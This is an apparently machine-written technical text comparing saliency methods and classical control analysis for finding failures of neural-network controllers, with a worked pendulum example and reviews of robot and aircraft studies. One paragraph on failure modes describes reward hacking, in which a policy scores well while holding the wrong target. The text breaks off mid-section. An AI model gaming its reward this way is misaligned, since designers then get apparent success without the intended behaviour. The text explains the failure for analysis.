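# Saliency methods and classical control analysis as ways of examining neural controllers

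## Neural controllers, feedback loops and the ways they fail

A neural controller is a neural network that turns measurements of a machine into continuous commands for it, such as motor torques or rudder angles. Researchers have used such networks to make humanoid robots walk, fly small aircraft and control the plasma in fusion experiments. Two kinds of method can help engineers find out how a controller might fail before it runs a real machine. Saliency methods, which come from research on explaining neural networks, give each input a relevance score, a number for how much that input contributed to a given command. Engineers use control theory, the discipline behind autopilots and power-station regulators, to analyse the network and the machine as one system and study whether it settles, oscillates or diverges.

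### The loop

The trained network is the policy, a function from the measured state to a command. The state is the list of quantities that, together with future commands, determine what the machine does next. For a pendulum, these quantities are the angle and the angular rate. The plant is the physical system that the policy controls, or a model of that system. At each step, the policy receives the state and outputs a command, the plant moves, and the policy receives the new state at the next step. The policy and plant together form the closed loop.

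A controller's outputs affect its later inputs, unlike those of an image classifier, where a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next. A slightly wrong torque alters every measurement that follows it, and later commands may cancel the error or amplify it.

Real loops have layers. In *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026), a network sets target positions for the 12 joints that the robot needs for walking, 50 times a second. A fixed formula then converts each target into a torque:

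torque = stiffness × (target position − measured position) − damping × joint velocity

The robot arm in *Tune to Learn* (2026) works the same way, with the network running at 50 steps a second and the torque formula at 1,000. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) points out that a policy learns with this inner formula in the loop, so the two cannot be treated independently. To the network, the formula is part of the plant. Changing the stiffness constant changes how the robot moves, even if the network's weights stay the same.

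### Training by reward

Engineers usually obtain the weights by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. After each step a reward function gives a number for how good the state and the command were. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode, that is, one run from a starting state to a time limit, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

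Training adjusts the weights to raise the average return over many episodes with varied starting states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses the same definitions to organise more than 250 papers on explaining what such policies do.

Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, trained a policy in simulation to control the roll and pitch of a small drone, then used it to fly the drone. At each step, the policy earned 0.5 for a roll angle within 3 degrees of the target, 0.5 for a pitch angle within 3 degrees, and 0.167 for each angle that changed by no more than 4.3 degrees a second. An aircraft that stays two degrees off target therefore earns as much as one that stays on target.

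Average return is the usual measure of a policy's quality because training maximises it, it needs no equations for the plant, and it ranks policies by a single number. But because it averages over episodes of finite length, it can hide instability. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, trained policies to press a simulated peg against a surface. An ordinary policy reached a return of about −100, and one with added stability constraints about −70, so the two looked similar by this measure. The researchers then ran 8,000 test trajectories at each of several points in training. Under the ordinary policy, some trajectories ended far from the goal, most of them oscillating and a fair number drifting. Their share stayed below 0.5% throughout, but it grew as training went on, while the learning curve remained steady.

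Song and colleagues attribute the drift to the length of the training episodes, which lasted 8 seconds. A flexible network can hold the peg near the goal for that long and collect the reward, even if the system would eventually come to rest somewhere else. The tests ran for 16 seconds, long enough for the drift to show. Song and colleagues leave open how often this happens in practice.

Return can also depend on tiny differences in the starting state. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shifted the starting torso angle of a simulated walker by 0.0005 degrees. Under the same policy, the runs diverged after about 50 steps and their total rewards differed noticeably. Young and Pugeault argue that the worst case often matters more than the average for a real machine.

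### A pendulum near upright

One small example can carry most of the ideas: a rod with a weight at the top and a motor at the pivot. Its plant and its policy are

angle acceleration = angle + command

command = −(2 × angle + 1 × angular rate), limited to between −1 and 1

The angle is in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees) and is zero when the rod stands upright. Gravity accelerates a rod of length L by (g/L) × sin(angle), where g is the acceleration of free fall. Near upright, the sine nearly equals the angle; at half a radian the two differ by about 4 percent. The first equation has no physical constants because using √(L/g) as the unit of time removes g and L. For a one-metre rod that unit is 0.32 seconds, so a policy running at 50 steps a second issues a new command every 0.06 units. A command of 1 is the torque that would hold the rod horizontal against gravity.

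Without a command, the rod's angular acceleration equals its angle from vertical. The further the rod leans, the harder gravity pulls it away from upright, so even a small lean keeps growing. A one-metre rod that starts at rest a hundredth of a radian off vertical leans by half a radian after 4.6 time units, or about 1.5 seconds. Shorter rods fall faster, which is how the control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) explains why a person can easily balance a long stick but not a very short one.

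The policy's first term pushes back with twice the lean, which is enough to overcome gravity, and its second term opposes the motion, which damps the swing. When the rod is at rest at an angle of 0.1, the command is −0.2, the acceleration is −0.1, and the rod starts back towards upright. The weights were chosen by hand rather than trained, but the policy is still a very small neural network, because two rectified linear units (units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise) reproduce it exactly, including the limit on its output. Trained policies often end in a smoother version of this limit. For example, the drone policy of Bøhn and colleagues uses a hyperbolic tangent to keep its output between −1 and 1.

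An equilibrium is a state in which the closed loop stays if nothing disturbs it. The upright rod at rest is one. There are two more, less obvious, at rest at angles of 1 and −1. At 1 the formula asks for a command of −2, the limit lets only −1 through, and gravity contributes +1, so the forces cancel and the rod hangs in balance at a steep lean. (At that lean the small-angle equation is no longer a good description of a real rod; the numbers hold for the model.)

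An equilibrium is stable if a small push produces only a small deviation. Engineers usually want a stronger form of stability, in which the deviation also dies away. Of the three equilibria, only upright is stable in either sense. The other two are unstable because the rod falls outward from 1.01 and returns to upright from 0.99.

The leaning equilibria exist only because of saturation, which occurs when a command reaches its limit and cannot increase further. Stein states that when commands are limited, no controller can stabilise an unstable plant from every starting state, only from those near enough to the equilibrium. Limits on how fast a command can change have the same effect. Stein illustrates the danger with two accidents that did not involve neural networks. A prototype of the Gripen fighter, an aircraft unstable by design, crashed on landing in 1989, and media reports that Stein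 cites blamed control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces could not move fast enough. At Chernobyl in 1986, the automatic power controller drove in all its available control rods at their maximum rate, which Stein describes as "too little control authority, applied too slowly".

Learned policies can first encounter saturation after training. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) left torque limits out of simulated training because saturation distorted the link between action and motion and made learning worse. It enforced the limits only on the real robot. That is a sensible trade for learning, but training gave the policy no experience of clipped torques.

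Delay is the time between a measurement and when the resulting command takes effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) defines an observation delay as one where the policy receives the state from some time ago and computes a command that would have suited that earlier state. When the pendulum's rod swings back through upright, the command is still based on the earlier lean, so it pushes the rod further over to the other side. If the delay is long enough, each swing is larger than the last.

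On its first flights, Bøhn and colleagues' drone oscillated so badly, especially in pitch, that they had to halve the policy's outputs to keep it flying. These oscillations had not appeared in simulation. The researchers first suspected that the simulator overstated the aircraft's natural damping, but cutting the simulated pitch damping tenfold helped only somewhat. They then took a policy trained with a 10-millisecond delay and lengthened the delay in simulation, which produced similar oscillations. A new policy trained with a 100-millisecond delay flew with almost no oscillation, although they believe the true delay is much shorter.

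### Unsafe and unintended behaviour

Some failures are dangerous as motion, whatever the designer had in mind. Control engineers have studied these longest, and three matter most:

- Divergence: the state moves away from the equilibrium and does not come back. The pendulum does this from rest at any angle beyond 1.
- Sustained oscillation: the system neither settles nor runs away. Even small oscillations can cost something. Song and colleagues mention extra tool wear, and possibly accidents.
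- Entry into a forbidden region: the state passes through a place that the designer has ruled out, such as a wall or a joint limit. A system can do this and still settle. Released from rest at 0.4, the pendulum swings about 0.07 past upright before it comes to rest, and anything standing there gets hit.

A machine can also do something unintended while its motion looks calm. The mildest such failure is steady error, in which the system settles in the wrong place. With a constant sideways push of 0.1, for example, the pendulum comes to rest leaning by 0.1 radians, nearly 6 degrees, where gravity and the push together exactly balance the command. The classical remedy is to add up the error over time and feed the sum back, so that even a small error eventually produces a large correction. A policy that computes its command from the present inputs alone cannot do this, as *Towards practical reinforcement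 learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) observes of earlier policies for fusion plasma. Supplying the sum as an input does not always remove the error either. Bøhn and colleagues gave their policy a slowly fading sum of past errors, and the drone still flew consistently off target, though no consistent offset appeared in simulation. Several changes, including a sum that did not fade and a more finely graded reward, at best reduced the error, but estimating the offset and adding it to the target worked.

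Reliance on the wrong input is harder to notice. Suppose the pendulum's policy also receives the motor temperature, and in training the temperature rose and fell with the lean. The policy could learn to balance partly by temperature, and would then go wrong in cold weather. Bøhn and colleagues kept their list of inputs short partly to prevent such spurious relationships. Their drone still showed a related fault. It rolled more slowly to the left than to the right because the simulator overestimated the propeller's twisting force, so the policy had learned to counteract a force that was largely absent in flight.

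The last kind of failure is pursuit of the wrong goal, where the reward function rewards something other than what the designer wanted. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists this "reward hacking" among the reasons why a reward function by itself guarantees nothing about behaviour. For example, a pendulum policy rewarded only for stillness could hold the rod motionless at half a radian and receive the full reward, so its closed loop would be stable around the wrong target. Return does not expose the mistake because the policy scores well on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), an early critique of how the field reports results, describes a milder case in which the learning curve showed successful optimisation but videos showed that the policy had not learned the desired behaviour.

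The two groups overlap, since a steady error of 6 degrees is a nuisance in open space but causes a collision beside a wall. Still, the division suggests which failures each kind of analysis might miss. Divergence, oscillation and entry into a forbidden region are failures of the closed loop, so a relevance score, which is computed from the policy alone, might not reveal them. A proof that the loop settles may miss reliance on a wrong input, because that is a fault in the policy. This guess may be too simple, because control theory also uses the network's own derivatives as feedback gains, which measure how strongly the command reacts to a small change in a measurement. The question is therefore which of these six failures each kind of analysis can reveal before they happen.

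## How saliency methods score the inputs of a continuous command

Researchers developed most saliency methods for image and text classifiers and later applied some of them to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Saulières notes this about SHAP, one of the methods below. The methods differ in what they compare the command with and in what their scores add up to.

Below, u is the command and x₁, …, xₙ are the inputs. For the pendulum, the pair (0.3, 0.1) means an angle of 0.3 and an angular rate of 0.1, and the command in that state is −(2 × 0.3 + 0.1) = −0.7.

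### Gradients, and gradients times inputs

Gradient saliency is the derivative of the command with respect to an input:

scoreᵢ = ∂u/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how much the command would change if one measurement changed slightly. The pendulum's scores are −2 for the angle and −1 for the rate whenever the command is within its limits. Adding them makes little sense, because one is torque per unit of angle and the other is torque per unit of angular rate. Their sizes also depend on the choice of units. If the angle were in degrees, its score would shrink from −2 to −0.035 and look minor beside the rate's, although the rod would move exactly as before.

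Multiplying each derivative by the input's current value removes the dependence on units:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂u/∂xᵢ

This method is called gradient times input. At (0.3, 0.1), its scores are −0.6 for the angle and −0.1 for the rate. Both scores are torques, and they sum exactly to the command of −0.7 because the policy is linear in this range and has no constant term. For a general network, the sum can be far from the command.

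*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference between the two scores with an investment example. Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into one holding and $1,000 into another, and capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second holding. Multiplying each derivative by the amount invested gives $105,000 and $10,000, which show how much each holding contributed to the final capital and rank the holdings in the opposite order. The paper calls the derivative a local score and the product a global one.

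Gradient times input implicitly uses zero as the reference point for every input. Zero is meaningful when a pendulum's angle is measured from upright. But suppose the sensor reads 0.5 when the rod is upright, and the policy subtracts this offset internally. At a true lean of 0.3, the sensor reads 0.8 and the angle's score is −1.6 instead of −0.6, with a constant of +1 inside the network making up the difference. The score has nearly tripled, although the rod's position and the torque are unchanged. Many training programs rescale each input by subtracting its average, so a zero input means "average for the training data".

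### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients make the reference point explicit. The user picks a baseline b, a state to compare with, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual state:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂u/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual state. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and proved that its scores sum to u(x) − u(b), the difference between the commands at the actual state and at the baseline, a property they call completeness. The scores therefore divide a change in command among the changes in the inputs. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.

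Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. A controller's command can be zero in many states, so this advice doesn't determine a single baseline. The pendulum's command is zero at the upright equilibrium and also at (0.2, −0.4), where the rod leans but is already swinging back. For the state (0.3, 0.1), the first baseline gives scores of −0.6 for the angle and −0.1 for the rate, while the second gives −0.2 and −0.5. Both pairs sum to −0.7, but the angle has the larger score in magnitude under the first baseline and the rate does under the second.

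Both calculations are correct, but they disagree because the first compares the state with standing still upright and the second compares it with coasting back from a lean. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). For a function that multiplies two inputs, moving the baseline changes the scores from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

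Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a short list of axioms singles out integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four replacement sets of axioms that do identify the method. The user still has to supply the baseline, which these axioms do not determine.

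### Shapley values and background data

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to the inputs of a model under the name SHAP. The method reveals the inputs one after another, records how much the expected command moves at each step, and averages over all possible orders:

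scoreᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes input i, and v(S) is the expected command when only the inputs in S are known. To estimate v(S), the usual implementation keeps those inputs at their actual values and fills in the others from background data, a sample of states that the user provides. The scores sum to the command minus the average command over the background data, so they are meant to explain why this command differs from a typical one.

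For a linear policy with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that each input's score reduces to its weight times its difference from the background average. If the background data average an angle of 0.1 and a rate of zero, the scores at an angle of 0.3 and a rate of 0.1 are −0.4 and −0.1. They sum to −0.5, which is the command of −0.7 minus the average command of −0.2.

Exact calculation requires evaluating every subset of the inputs, so each added input doubles the work. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at 15 or 20 inputs. Above that, programs sample subsets instead.

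A more serious difficulty for controllers is that filling in inputs separately treats them as independent, which they rarely are in a closed loop. A pendulum recovering from a lean to the right mostly moves left, so angle and rate tend to have opposite signs. Combining the angle from one moment with the rate from another can produce a state that the loop may never have visited, in which the rod leans far out and is still moving outward fast. The policy's command in that state can be arbitrary, but the average still includes it.

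*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares ordinary SHAP with a causal version on a policy that controls a robot arm moving a lever to a target angle. The policy receives eight inputs, including three joint angles and the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever. In the causal version, changing a joint angle also changes the distances that depend on it. The researchers ran the trained policy on the real arm for 15 episodes and took their background data from the episodes that didn't contain the moments they wanted to explain. While the arm pushed the lever, ordinary SHAP gave more weight to the distances and the causal version gave more to the joint angles. Remman and colleagues prefer the causal ranking because it agrees better with human intuition. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't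 show which ranking describes the network better, because the two versions measure the effects of different interventions.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the network's internal structure. It starts with the output value and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it at each unit among the units below. Let aⱼ be the output of unit j in one layer, wⱼₖ the weight from it to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ the relevance that unit k has received from above. The basic rule, known as LRP-0, is

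Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

Each unit divides its relevance among the lower units in proportion to what each fed into it. The shares at each unit sum to one, so the total relevance is the same in every layer and the input scores sum to the command. This is called conservation of relevance.

Within its limits, the pendulum's policy is a network of two rectified linear units (ReLUs) without biases, the constants that a network adds inside its units:

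command = −ReLU(2 × angle + rate) + ReLU(−2 × angle − rate)

At (0.3, 0.1) the first unit outputs 0.7 and the second outputs zero. The first unit therefore receives all of the −0.7 and divides it in the ratio 0.6 to 0.1, which gives −0.6 for the angle and −0.1 for the rate. Gradient times input gave the same two numbers, and it always does in a ReLU network without biases. The proof works backwards from the output:

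1. At the output, the relevance is the command itself, which equals the command times its derivative with respect to itself, 1.
2. Suppose that every unit in some layer has relevance Rₖ = aₖgₖ, where gₖ is the derivative of the command with respect to aₖ.
3. An inactive unit outputs zero, so it has no relevance to pass on. An active ReLU outputs exactly what it receives, so aₖ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ. This is the denominator in the LRP rule, and the two cancel. What remains is Rⱼ = aⱼ × Σₖ wⱼₖgₖ, summed over the active units.
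4. By the chain rule, that sum is the derivative of the command with respect to aⱼ. The pattern therefore holds one layer further down, and eventually at the inputs, where it reads xᵢ × ∂u/∂xᵢ.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gave an early proof that the relevance scores equal gradient times input. The proof also covers networks with biases, provided the biases are included in the denominator. Each bias then takes a share of the relevance, so the input scores no longer sum to the command. If the biases are left out of the denominator, the scores sum to the command again but no longer equal gradient times input.

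For a ReLU controller, basic LRP contains no information beyond the gradient and the state, and it is harder to compute. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, trace noisy LRP results to denominators close to zero, which occur when the contributions to a unit nearly cancel. The usual remedy is to add a small constant ε to the denominator, but this can distort the scores. At (0.2, −0.39), the pendulum's angle contributes 0.4 to the first unit and its rate contributes −0.39, for a sum of 0.01. The exact scores are −0.4 and +0.39, and an ε of 0.01 at that unit halves them both. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing gradient times input instead, because that calculation has no denominator.

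LRP differs from the gradient when a network uses other activation functions or other propagation rules. Ancona and colleagues proved that for an activation function f, LRP replaces the slope f′(z) in the chain rule with the ratio f(z)/z. For a hyperbolic tangent, the function that limits the output of Bøhn and colleagues' drone policy, this ratio is the average slope between zero and z, which stays well above zero where the curve has flattened out. For functions that do not pass through zero, such as the sigmoid, the ratio can become very large, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then did not produce meaningful scores.

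### From class scores to signed torques

In a classifier, an output of zero usually marks the decision boundary, so Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, read a positive score as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it. For a torque, zero is one command among many, and the sign gives the direction. The pendulum's angle score of −0.6 supports the command of −0.7 because both have the same sign, whereas a score of +0.6 would have opposed it.

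Letzgus and colleagues argue that real-valued outputs call for two changes. First, conservation matters more, because scores that sum to the output can carry its physical unit. An engineer can then say that the angle accounts for 0.6 units of torque, whereas a classifier's heatmap only ranks pixels. Second, the user should state which output value to compare with. In their example, an auction receives bids of 1,100 and 900. Relative to a price of zero, both bidders get about equal credit for the selling price, but relative to a reserve price of 1,000, only the higher bidder gets any.

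A controller's command often has an obvious reference value other than zero. Under a constant push of 0.1, the pendulum rests at a lean of 0.1 with a steady command of −0.2. If the command jumps to −0.7, an engineer who wants to know why needs an explanation of the extra −0.5. Integrated gradients can divide this difference among the inputs directly, with the resting state as the baseline. LRP can't, because subtracting the reference value of −0.2 from the network's output changes only a bias in the last layer and leaves the input scores as they were. Letzgus and colleagues propose either training a second network on the shifted function or rewriting the last layers so that the reference value affects how the relevance is divided.

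Many LRP rules for image networks assume that pixel values are never negative, but joint angles and velocities are negative about half the time. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes a biomechanical model with negative inputs, uses the w² rule in the first layer to avoid this problem. This rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values. On the pendulum, it would always give the angle four fifths of the command and the rate one fifth. When the rod passes through upright at a rate of 0.5, the angle is zero and the command of −0.5 comes entirely from the rate, but the rule would still give the angle −0.4.

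### Kim and Choi's rules for robot arms

Kim and Choi (2021), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, examined policies that receive a camera image together with joint positions and velocities, and output a torque for each joint. They started from the z⁺ rule, a form of LRP that divides relevance using only the positive weights and therefore needs non-negative inputs and a positive output.

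Negative torques break the rule and also cause what Kim and Choi call relevance degradation. Suppose one hidden unit drives a torque of +5 at the shoulder and −5 at the elbow. Its relevance from the two joints sums to zero, although both torques depend on it completely. Kim and Choi fix this by flipping the signs of the weights leading to a negative torque, which makes the torque positive without changing its size. The relevance passed back then measures how much a unit contributed to the torque's size, regardless of direction.

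At the input layer they do the same for negative inputs, flipping the input and its weights together so that every product stays the same. The resulting rule is equivalent to

Rⱼ = Σₖ max(0, xⱼwⱼₖ) / Σᵢ max(0, xᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

The printed equation omits the factor Rₖ, which the method needs. For the pendulum at (0.3, 0.1), the rule gives scores of 0.6 and 0.1, which are the earlier scores without their minus signs.

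The two methods give different scores when the inputs oppose each other. At (0.2, −0.3) the rod leans to one side and is swinging back. The angle contributes −0.4 to the torque command and the rate contributes +0.3, which brakes the swing, so the command is −0.1. Gradient times input reports these two contributions as the scores. Kim and Choi's rule gives the angle the full 0.1 and the rate zero, because the rate's product is negative in the only active unit. The rule therefore gives no score to an input that reduces the size of the command. In a controller this input is often the velocity, which damps the motion, so the rule may partly explain Kim and Choi's finding that their policies rely on velocity the least.

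Their other modification deals with several outputs at once. A small turn of the shoulder moves the hand much further than the same turn of the wrist, so adding up the relevance from all joints equally would overstate the wrist. Kim and Choi give each joint j a weight αⱼ, proportional to

movement of the end-effector when only joint j's torque acts / torque at joint j

where the end-effector is the hand or tool at the end of the arm. An input's total score is the sum of its scores for the individual torques, each multiplied by the joint's weight. If equal torques turned both joints by the same small angle, a shoulder one metre from the hand would count ten times as much as a wrist ten centimetres from it. When no model of the arm is available, Kim and Choi set every weight to 1.

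The weights include the plant in the calculation, which none of the other scores do, but only for a single time step and one joint at a time. They therefore measure how far a torque moves the hand now, but not how the policy will respond to that movement.

### Where the scores cancel, vanish or disagree

The table gives the pendulum's scores in four states. Each pair lists the angle's score first and the rate's second, and the integrated gradients use the upright equilibrium as their baseline.

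| State | Command | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | −0.7 | −2, −1 | −0.6, −0.1 | −0.6, −0.1 |
| (0.2, −0.4) | 0 | −2, −1 | −0.4, +0.4 | −0.4, +0.4 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −2, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.67, −0.33 |

The last two columns agree in the first three states because the policy is linear there. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and some related methods give the same scores on a linear model with a zero baseline.

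At (0.2, −0.4) the motor is idle because the contributions from the push against the lean and the braking of the swing cancel. The motor is also idle at the upright equilibrium, but for a different reason, which can be seen from the scores but not from the command alone. Percentages would be useless here because each input's share of a zero command is undefined.

At the equilibrium every contribution is zero, because the command is zero and the inputs are at their baseline. But the policy's response to small deviations from this state determines whether the rod stays up. If the weight on the angle were 0.5 instead of 2, the motor's push would be only half the lean angle, too weak to overcome gravity, and the rod would fall after any small disturbance. Gradient times input and integrated gradients would still give zero for both inputs at the equilibrium. Only the gradient with respect to the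 angle would change, from −2 to −0.5.

At (0.6, 0.6) the policy's output is −1.8, which the limit clips to −1. Small changes in either input leave the command at −1, so the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input. Integrated gradients also count the part of the path before saturation. Moving from upright to this state, the command reaches its limit five ninths (1/1.8) of the way along. The average gradient is therefore five ninths of (−2, −1), and multiplying by 0.6 gives scores of −0.67 and −0.33, which sum to −1. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.2), where the command is already −1, integrated gradients would give both inputs a score of zero.

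Shapley values with the same upright reference give the angle a score of −0.7 and the rate a score of −0.3. Each score is an average over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from their reference values to their actual ones. If the angle is changed first, it accounts for the whole −1 and the rate adds nothing. If the rate is changed first, it accounts for −0.6 and the angle adds the remaining −0.4.

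LRP's scores depend on how the programmer has implemented the limit. If a single unit clips its output, LRP divides the −1 in the ratio 1.2 to 0.6, which again gives −0.67 and −0.33. Two ReLUs with biases can compute the same function, but both are inactive in this state, so LRP assigns the entire −1 to the output bias and zero to the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues criticise LRP for this dependence on implementation, which also makes it harder to compare two controllers. A third option is to explain the value before the limit, as *Not Just a Black Box* did for classifiers that end in a nonlinear function. This gives scores of −1.2 and −0.6, which add up to more torque than the motor can deliver.

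These numbers can't be used to predict where the rod goes next. Integrated gradients give −0.6 and −0.3 at (0.3, 0.3), nearly the same as at (0.6, 0.6), but the rod recovers from the first state and falls from the second. A zero gradient indicates that the motor has reached its limit, but the rod can still recover. The gradient is also zero when the rod is at rest at 0.6, and the rod returns to upright from there.

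## What relevance scores have shown about learned controllers

A relevance score is faithful if it describes the network correctly, but a faithful score may still give no warning of a failure. Researchers who have scored the inputs of trained controllers have mostly checked whether the scores are faithful. Their checks range from comparing scoring methods to flying a simulated aircraft with the control law that the scores imply.

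### Robot arms and irrelevant parts of the image

Kim and Choi applied their propagation rules to four policies. Three controlled simulated arms, which had to reach a target, insert a peg into a hole, or open a door with a hook. The fourth controlled a real Baxter robot that had to bring a block in its right hand to its left hand. This policy received no measurements from the left arm, so it had to locate the left hand in the camera image. Each network reduces the image to feature points, the coordinates of things it has learned to locate.

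Relevance was high in places unrelated to the task. In the reaching task there were two, near the top and bottom edges of the image. In the peg task there was one, on top of the desk. In the door task, the irrelevant points scored higher than the relevant ones. The arms still completed every task, and Kim and Choi conclude that a policy can succeed without using task-relevant image features.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Kim and Choi did not cover any of these points to see whether the arm still worked. The high scores could also have a more ordinary explanation. Suppose a feature point sits on a corner of the desk and never moves. Its coordinates are constant, so they act like a bias inside the network. Scoring rules that use zero as the reference give this constant a share of the torque, as they did with the pendulum's sensor offset. The network's dependence on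 the desk is harmless while the desk stays where it is, but moving the desk would change the torque. The heatmap may therefore point to a real weakness that would appear only when the background changes. Kim and Choi report no runs with an altered background, so they did not test whether the scores predict this failure.

In ordinary runs, the image had a large share of the relevance at the first step, but its share then fell as that of the joint positions rose. This makes sense, because the joint angles alone don't reveal where the target is at the start. When the target moved in the middle of a run, the share of the joint positions dropped suddenly and the shares of the image and the velocities rose, but the positions recovered their share a few steps later. Averaged over a run, the image received about 20 percent of the relevance in simulated reaching, 60 percent in peg insertion, 30 percent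 in door opening and 35 percent on the Baxter.

Since nobody knows the true relevance of an input, Kim and Choi checked their results by comparing three scoring methods, which gave similar shares. This agreement is weak support because all three methods work backwards through the same weights and, as Kim and Choi used them, measure contributions from zero. Their scores for a constant input could therefore all be wrong in the same way.

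### Hiding measurements and blocking joints

Removing an input and observing the effect is a more direct test. *Representation Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms in Robotic Environments* (Taghian Jazi, 2022) did this with two simulated robots rewarded for moving forward quickly. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner and Walker2D is an upright walker, and each has six motors. The policies were graph neural networks, which keep each body part's measurements together, so LRP could give each part its own score. Taghian Jazi trained ten policies per robot and averaged the scores over 20 episodes of each policy.

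The scores ranked body parts by how much their measurements matter and joints by how much their motors matter. To test these rankings, Taghian Jazi trained agents from scratch with either one body part's measurements hidden or one motor blocked. If the rankings were right, performance should drop most when the hidden measurements or blocked motor had a high score.

| Robot and change | LRP score | Result for newly trained agents |
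|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, torso or back thigh hidden | Highest | Large loss |
| HalfCheetah, front foot hidden | Above three other leg parts | Smaller loss than the score suggested |
| HalfCheetah, back thigh blocked | Highest | Large loss |
| Walker2D, torso hidden | Highest by far | Agents learned no useful policy |
| Walker2D, left lower leg hidden | Low | About the same loss as for the higher-scoring thighs |
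| Walker2D, either foot blocked | Highest | Large loss |
| Walker2D, left thigh blocked | High | Better performance than with all motors working |

The clearest successes are unsurprising because the reward depends on how fast the torso moves. Taghian Jazi attributes the failure on the left thigh to joints that behave unexpectedly or that a good policy doesn't need.

The test may account for some of the misses. The scores describe a finished policy, but the experiment measures how well a different policy can learn without the part's measurements. A policy may depend heavily on one measurement when another would serve equally well. A new agent would learn to use the other and perform about as well, even though the score was correct. This may have happened with HalfCheetah's front shin, since agents without its measurements did badly early in training and later caught up. The new agents also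 had ordinary fully connected networks, which Taghian Jazi chose to show that the ranking did not depend on the architecture. Hiding the measurements from the original policies would have been a better test of faithfulness.

A more basic problem with the ranking of motors is that it ignores the motion each torque causes, which depends on the robot's masses, limb lengths and contact with the ground. Taghian Jazi calculated a joint's importance by averaging the relevance that its torque passed back to the body parts, so there is little reason to expect the ranking to predict what happens when a motor stops.

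It remains unknown whether the original policies would have fallen over, because the experiment used new agents that had a full training run to adapt. A robot whose sensor fails in mid-stride has no such chance. The experiment does resemble a test of failure prediction, since a hidden measurement is like a dead sensor and a blocked joint is like a dead motor. Taghian Jazi suggests using the scores to judge how serious a fault is. Taghian, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of deep reinforcement learning algorithms in robotic domains*, present the same approach as a way to compare policies and to reason about recovery from faults.

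### Linear control laws for a business jet

Researchers at Delft University of Technology used SHAP to recover a control law, a formula that gives the command for every state. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, Van Zijl (2022) studied a controller that keeps learning while it flies a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation jet. One small network sets the elevator, which pitches the nose up or down. Another sets the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and the rudder, which yaws it.

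SHAP assumes that the network stays fixed, but these networks changed during flight. Van Zijl therefore looked for stretches of at least four seconds in which no weight changed by more than 5 percent of the overall range of the weights. In a flight of 270 seconds with a climb, a descent and several turns, such stretches covered 77 percent of the time for the elevator network and 68 percent for the other. Within each stretch, van Zijl plotted the SHAP value of each input against the input itself. The plots were straight lines, although the networks consist of hyperbolic tangents and could have produced curves. The slopes of the lines gave a simple law for the elevator, measured from its resting position:

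elevator = a₁ × pitch rate + a₂ × angle of attack + a₃ × pitch angle + a₄ × pitch-rate error

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing, and the pitch-rate error is the actual pitch rate minus the desired one.

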